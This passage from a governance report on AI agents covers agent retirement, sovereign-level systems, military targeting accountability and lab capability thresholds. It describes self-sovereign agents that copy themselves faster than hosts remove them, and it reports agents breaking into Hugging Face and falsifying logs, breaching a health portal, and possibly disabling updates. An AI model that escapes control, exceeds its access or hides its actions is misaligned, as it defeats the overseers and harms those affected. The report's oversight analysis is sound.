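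In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry body, 82% of organisations had discovered at least one unknown AI agent in the past year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*. The article also reports that 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see the agents on their network. At least half of all respondents must therefore have been highly confident even though their organisation had recently found an agent it didn't know about. Some may have become confident because they found it. The respondents were 418 IT and security professionals, who answered online in January 2026 (The Paypers, *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*). Token Security, which sells security for agents, commissioned the survey. The results do not show how many agents remain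 hidden.

Surveys of employees suggest the same, but they count AI tools of every kind, and a chatbot that rewrites an email is much less dangerous than an agent with a database password. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* (2026) reports on a Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees, in which between a fifth and a third used AI outside the IT department's control. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 90% of executives were confident that they could see which AI tools their organisation used, while 52% of employees admitted using some without approval. Security Buzz's *AvePoint Report Finds AI Adoption Outpacing Enterprise Oversight* comes closer to measuring unapproved agents, reporting that 21.1% of respondents could not determine whether employees were building agents with unapproved tools.

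Deleting an agent like Mara's as soon as the company finds it could break the sales forecast, and punishing her would teach her colleagues to hide their own agents. Unless the agent is doing harm, the company can first remove its ability to write to the database or send email, then name an owner and decide whether to approve, replace or retire the agent. Employees are more likely to report their agents if completing the profile for a small tool takes an hour rather than a month.

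### Retirement

Only 21% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey had a formal process for decommissioning agents. Research also offers little guidance on decommissioning. Casper and Mindermann identify retirement as a gap in their own report and say future work should cover deleting or exporting data, revoking credentials, ending sub-agents and background tasks, releasing computing resources and preserving audit evidence.

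A planned retirement should follow a different order from an emergency stop, because a healthy agent can finish its work before it loses its credentials:

1. Mark the agent as deprecated and tell its users when it will stop.
2. Find everything that depends on it. AWS's *Agent lifecycle and deployment processes* warns that if nobody has documented these connections, retiring one agent can make others fail. The logs should cover at least a year, because a job that runs every January will not show up in last month's records.
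3. Stop new tasks, let the agent finish those that are nearly done, and give the rest to a named person or a tested successor. The handover should list what the agent has already done, so that nobody pays a refund twice.
4. Revoke every credential, including those of sub-agents and scheduled jobs.
5. Save the logs together with the instructions, tool settings and profile that explain them. Delete personal data from the agent's memory unless the law requires the organisation to keep it.
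6. Leave the agent switched off for a month before deleting it, and watch for attempts to use its old credentials. An attempt means that a copy is still running or that someone has missed a dependency.

The logs have to outlast the agent. If a Class 4 agent makes its last decision on June 30 and the organisation keeps logs for a year, someone must be able to retrieve them until the following June 30, even if the agent's team no longer exists. The central logging team is a safer choice to keep that access than the agent's former owner.

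An agent without an owner will not be retired this way, because nobody is left to start the process. Organisations can find such agents by comparing the owners in their register with the current list of employees. They can also look for credentials that are in use but belong to no registered agent. AWS recommends reviewing all agents every quarter, including those that staff built without writing code.

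Expiry dates on credentials stop some of the agents that a review misses. If an agent's credentials last 90 days and only a named owner can renew them, an abandoned agent stops within 90 days of its last renewal. This works well for Classes 1 and 2. At Class 4, an expired credential could cut off a public service because someone was on leave. The system should therefore alert the owner and the deputy a month in advance, and the fallback service should be ready if neither responds.

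## Sovereign-level systems

Class 5 contains agents that carry out a state function or run infrastructure a country depends on. Their owner is often a government or a company the government cannot allow to fail, which weakens controls that work for other agents. For example, a regulator can't order the shutdown of an agent that runs the power grid, as it could with a shop's refund agent, if that would leave the country without electricity.

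### Three meanings of "sovereign"

On the five-class scale, an agent is "sovereign-level" because of what it does, such as directing air strikes or running critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would quickly harm a whole country, such as electricity, water, telecommunications and payments. The EU AI Act's high-risk list is narrower and covers AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

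Whether an agent is Class 4 or Class 5 depends on what its failure would stop. A benefits agent that wrongly refuses some applicants is Class 4, because those applicants can appeal and everyone else still gets paid. An agent running the only system that pays the country's pensions would be Class 5.

Governments and cloud companies usually use "sovereign AI" to mean AI under one country's control, including its data, hardware and encryption keys. Storing the data in the country does not guarantee that control, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities require an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is abroad. A ministry that holds the only encryption key is better protected, but a model usually has to read the data unencrypted, so the ministry also needs control of the hardware. Sovereignty does not determine the risk class, so a translation tool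 on a ministry's own servers may be Class 2 while a power grid agent on a foreign cloud is Class 5.

A "self-sovereign" agent has nothing to do with states. It is an agent that keeps itself running without an owner.

### Agents without an owner

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe how such an agent could work. It would earn money online, pay for its own computing with cryptocurrency and copy itself to new servers. They regard this as a near-term possibility and set out four levels:

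| Level | What the agent can do | How someone can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Works with accounts and computing that a sponsor provides | End the program or revoke its credentials |
| 2 | Earns enough to cover its own running costs | Shut down the server or account it runs on |
| 3 | Starts copies of itself on other servers | Remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4 | Also rewrites its own strategies and code | As Level 3, but the agent adapts to countermeasures |

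At Level 3, the agent persists if copies start faster than people remove them. Suppose that, on average, each copy starts another every five days and hosting companies find and remove each copy after ten days. The number of copies then grows by about 10% a day, and ten copies become about 200 in a month. If the companies removed each copy after three days instead, the copies would probably die out.

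The evidence that agents can support themselves is thin. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with those earnings and that running cost would just about pay for itself, but nobody has demonstrated one. In one set of realistic freelance jobs, agents completed only 2.5%, though that result predates the models of late 2026.

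A self-sovereign agent cannot meet even the Class 1 requirements, because all of them depend on an owner. Someone has to accept the remaining risk, answer complaints, revoke credentials and retire the agent. Better behaviour would not solve this, because there would still be nobody to compensate a stranger the agent harmed by accident.

Some designs leave a person partly in charge. If the developer and all the copies share one wallet, the developer can hinder the agents by withdrawing the money. If instead each copy keeps its own wallet and the developer only receives a share of its surplus, the developer may be unable to stop the agents. Such an agent should not pass any release gate until someone can stop it. Some people will launch these agents anyway, so the companies that sell computing, models and payment services have to provide protection, for example by requiring a reachable owner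 for every account.

### What changes at Class 5

A customer who loses money because of a bank's agent can complain to a regulator or go to court. When the state owns the agent, courts and parliaments can still review its conduct, but they may not get the evidence. A victim in another country may have no access to those courts, and international bodies often cannot enforce their findings.

Harm can also cross borders quickly. In August 2003, alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, so the operators did not realise that power lines were failing. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The software was conventional, but an agent that misreads the state of a grid could cause the same chain of events.

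Secrecy limits outside checks. Outsiders find fewer mistakes because a grid operator cannot publish its weak points, nor an army its targets. The owner can also use secrecy to hide mistakes.

Finally, the agent's work has to continue when the agent stops. If a refund agent is stopped, customers can wait in a queue. But electricity supply has to match demand from second to second, so a person or another system must take over a grid agent's work almost at once.

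### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of input to help the American military choose and coordinate strikes. According to public accounts, people approve those strikes, so Maven may not count as an agent in the sense used here. It is still the best-documented recent case of how accountability is affected when AI becomes part of a state function.

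On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and other counts differ slightly. American forces used Maven in a campaign that hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the United States had committed a war crime. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by November 26, and no later release is known.

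The account of what went wrong comes from the press. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation spoke anonymously for the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They described a series of failures:

- The military's records still listed the site as a base, although walls had separated the school from the base by 2017.
- One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database.
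- Maven cut part of the planning from hours to minutes.
- Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information. It is unclear why they did.
- The Pentagon had cut the regional command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications. It also cites former military officials who blamed the strike on people and stale data rather than AI. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* says the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school.

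Palantir told reporters that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding errors in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*).

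If the officials' account is right, nobody was clearly responsible for checking how old the information was. Staff relied on the software, the supplier regarded the data as the government's responsibility, and planners did not have to consult the team that might have asked about its age. People familiar with the contracts said that the government was responsible for the data, but that users often come to understand such tools differently. An approver who believes that the software has already checked the data will look for other problems.

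The number of targets made careful review even harder. Reviewing 1,000 targets at 30 minutes each takes 500 hours, which is a little over a week for a team of ten or about three months for one person. The officials did not know whether a review would have raised doubts about the school, and an overloaded reviewer would have been less likely to notice a problem.

Attempts to hold someone accountable had achieved little by late November. More than 120 House Democrats and 46 Senate Democrats wrote to the Pentagon in March. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that lawmakers demanded the findings again in July. The UN report is not binding, though Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that it could support later cases in international courts. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports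 that the United States denied the mission's claims and decided to leave the UN Human Rights Council.

In another incident, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in 2026 because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*. They called off the operation after officials found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The story comes from four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* adds that the analyst had also used AI to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. A reader could easily have mistaken the chatbot's guess for checked intelligence, so reports should mark which claims came from a model and who verified them.

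### What Class 5 adds

These differences lead to four requirements on top of those for Class 4.

The first is independent validation by a body with security clearance, because outsiders cannot see secret evidence. This body needs its own budget, access to the data as well as the software, and the power to refuse the agent's release. If it reports to the legislature, the agency that wants the agent cannot simply ignore it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend regular outside reviews. For these, the operator can give reviewers the latest hash from a tamper-evident log, which lets them detect later changes to the secret entries without seeing them.

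Validation has to cover the data. A simple rule could block strikes on any target that nobody had verified in the past year. It would probably have stopped the Minab strike until someone looked at a recent image, provided the database recorded when someone last actually checked the target, not just when someone last copied the entry.

Major actions also need several people's authorisation, so that one mistaken, bribed or impersonated person cannot order them. Requiring more people makes misuse harder but can delay an urgent action. Suppose each authorised person is reachable 95% of the time and there is a 1% chance that an attacker controls any one of them:

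| Rule | Chance that enough people are reachable | Chance that an attacker controls enough people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 person | 95% | 1 in 100 |
| 2 out of 2 | 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 out of 3 | 99.3% | About 1 in 3,400 |
| 3 out of 5 | 99.9% | About 1 in 100,000 |

"2 out of 3" and "3 out of 5" are each better than one person on both measures. The figures assume that the people decide independently. The protection is much weaker if they all report to the same commander or look at the same faulty screen. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest requiring several agents to agree before a high-stakes action, in addition to a person's approval. Agents that share a model may make the same mistakes, so their agreement should not replace that approval.

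Operators also have to practice running the function by hand. In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored it within hours, largely by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them.

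Manual operation needs enough trained people, too. If a grid agent makes one decision a minute and an operator needs five minutes for each, five operators have to be on duty at all times, which takes at least 21 people working 40-hour weeks. A country that cannot keep that many trained staff needs a simpler way to run the grid by hand, with fewer decisions and perhaps less efficient use of power stations.

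The last requirement is control over suppliers. Palantir staff work at the American command's headquarters to keep Maven running, so the command depends on the company's people as well as its software. The operator of a Class 5 agent should know every component and be able to block updates, revoke a supplier's access and continue without that supplier. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a register of trusted components and a list of approved tools and versions. The contract should specify who checks the data, and the operator should make sure users know its terms.

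A practical test for a sovereign-level system is whether its function could continue for a month if a foreign supplier cut off the model. A country with a second model and trained operators might pass while still using foreign technology. This test is more practical than requiring full national control, which is expensive and may result in a worse system.

### Whether anyone should run a Class 5 agent

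Meeting these requirements might not be enough. In May 2026, the Five Eyes agencies advised organisations to keep agents to low-risk tasks, which would leave Class 5 empty. They also said organisations should never give agents broad access to critical systems. One of their reasons is that reliable methods for evaluating agents' security do not yet exist. They also warn that an agent told to keep a system running might disable security updates to avoid restarts, which would be dangerous in a power station.

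The agencies recommend this caution until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. They also acknowledge that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so the number of sovereign-level systems is already growing.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, rank agents by how much control people give up. The highest level is an agent that can write and run its own code without human limits. They argue that risks to people rise with each level, because whenever a person hands over a decision, an unpredictable model can do harm without anyone intervening. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people discovered the error by comparing the warning with other systems.

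Their argument concerns autonomy, so it does not match Class 5 exactly. It would rule out a fully autonomous hobby project but not a grid agent that can only choose between switching plans engineers have already approved. It rests on an analysis of values and risks, not on measured accident rates. People also make terrible mistakes without AI. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, an error that investigators blamed on overwhelmed staff.

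Governments that deploy AI mainly argue that they need its speed. According to Military Times, Palantir built Maven under a Pentagon contract to cope with an overload of information. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy, which aims to give AI models to three million military and civilian staff. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that Hegseth also announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. Civilian programmes usually start with less dangerous work. Ukraine's Diia.AI, launched in 2025, can issue an income certificate through a chat, a task closer to Class 4.

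The American government is on both sides of this dispute. The National Security Agency, which co-wrote the advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks, is part of the Pentagon.

Speed is an advantage when the task is urgent, such as isolating a damaged power line, but less of one when the aim is to do more of something that may be wrong. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, thinks that checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

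The case for leaving the class empty is strongest for agents that could take an irreversible action on their own, because testing cannot establish the very low failure rates such actions require. It is weaker for agents that only recommend actions or whose commands all pass through an interlock. But even an agent that only makes recommendations can be dangerous if people have no time to disagree with it, as Minab suggests. A government should therefore allow such an agent only if its staff can review the recommendations as fast as the agent makes them.

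### Contacts between states

If a Class 5 agent harms another country, its operator needs an escalation contact in that country's government, which may otherwise mistake an accident for an attack. The United States and China took a first step in September 2026 by announcing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and the American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI".

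The channel lacks most of what it needs to be usable. According to Fakti.bg's *US, China set up AI incident hotline*, the announcement did not specify its format, the institutions involved or how they would respond. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each country first needs a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents. The two governments then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other of incidents, and probably on technical staff to run the channel.

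Triolo expects one trigger to be an agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Agents have already done this between companies and across other borders. VOA cites reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. With a low threshold, the two countries would report such cases early but could overload the channel with minor incidents. If they waited for something as serious as a hospital shutdown, the first message might arrive after the damage.

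Governments also have a reason to send incident reports late or leave things out, because a report can reveal a weakness or a secret project. Triolo says the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

In November, the US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent described the agreement both as human involvement in "any" military decision, which could cover the choice of every target, and as a ban on autonomy in "major military actions", which could leave most targets out. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement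 would work or how anyone would monitor it.

A requirement for human involvement is also easy to meet. By the American military's account, people made the final decisions in the Iran campaign, so the strike on Minab would have complied. A more useful agreement would specify what the person has to check and how much time they have to check it.

### When a model crosses a laboratory's threshold

AI laboratories use a separate system that classifies models by capability. A laboratory defines a dangerous capability in advance, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If a model reaches the threshold for that capability, the laboratory has to apply stronger safeguards. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models at its "High" level, and also during development for models at its "Critical" level.

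When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, for example, it could no longer rule out that the model could help people with basic scientific training make such weapons, though it had not established this. It therefore added filters against dangerous requests and tighter protection against theft of the model, including a rule that two people must authorise access to it.

More recently, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026 that it had met its policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold applies if the company either observes such acceleration or expects it. Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

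Five days earlier, the evaluator METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI assistance with the research. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because publishing it could help other developers accelerate. A laboratory can therefore limit outside scrutiny much as a state can.

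Crossing the threshold did not stop Anthropic from going public nine days after the disclosure, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). This kind of threshold is a promise that the laboratory itself makes, measures and can revise, and the laboratory has a commercial interest in the result. Declaring the threshold met on the basis of a forecast was more cautious than waiting for proof, which could have meant the safeguards came too late.

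The operator of a Class 5 agent cannot use a laboratory's threshold as a risk class, because a model below every threshold can still black out a city if someone connects it to the grid. But the operator should require its supplier to report every threshold a model crosses, and treat each report as a reason for a full review. A more capable model may find ways around limits that worked on the previous one.
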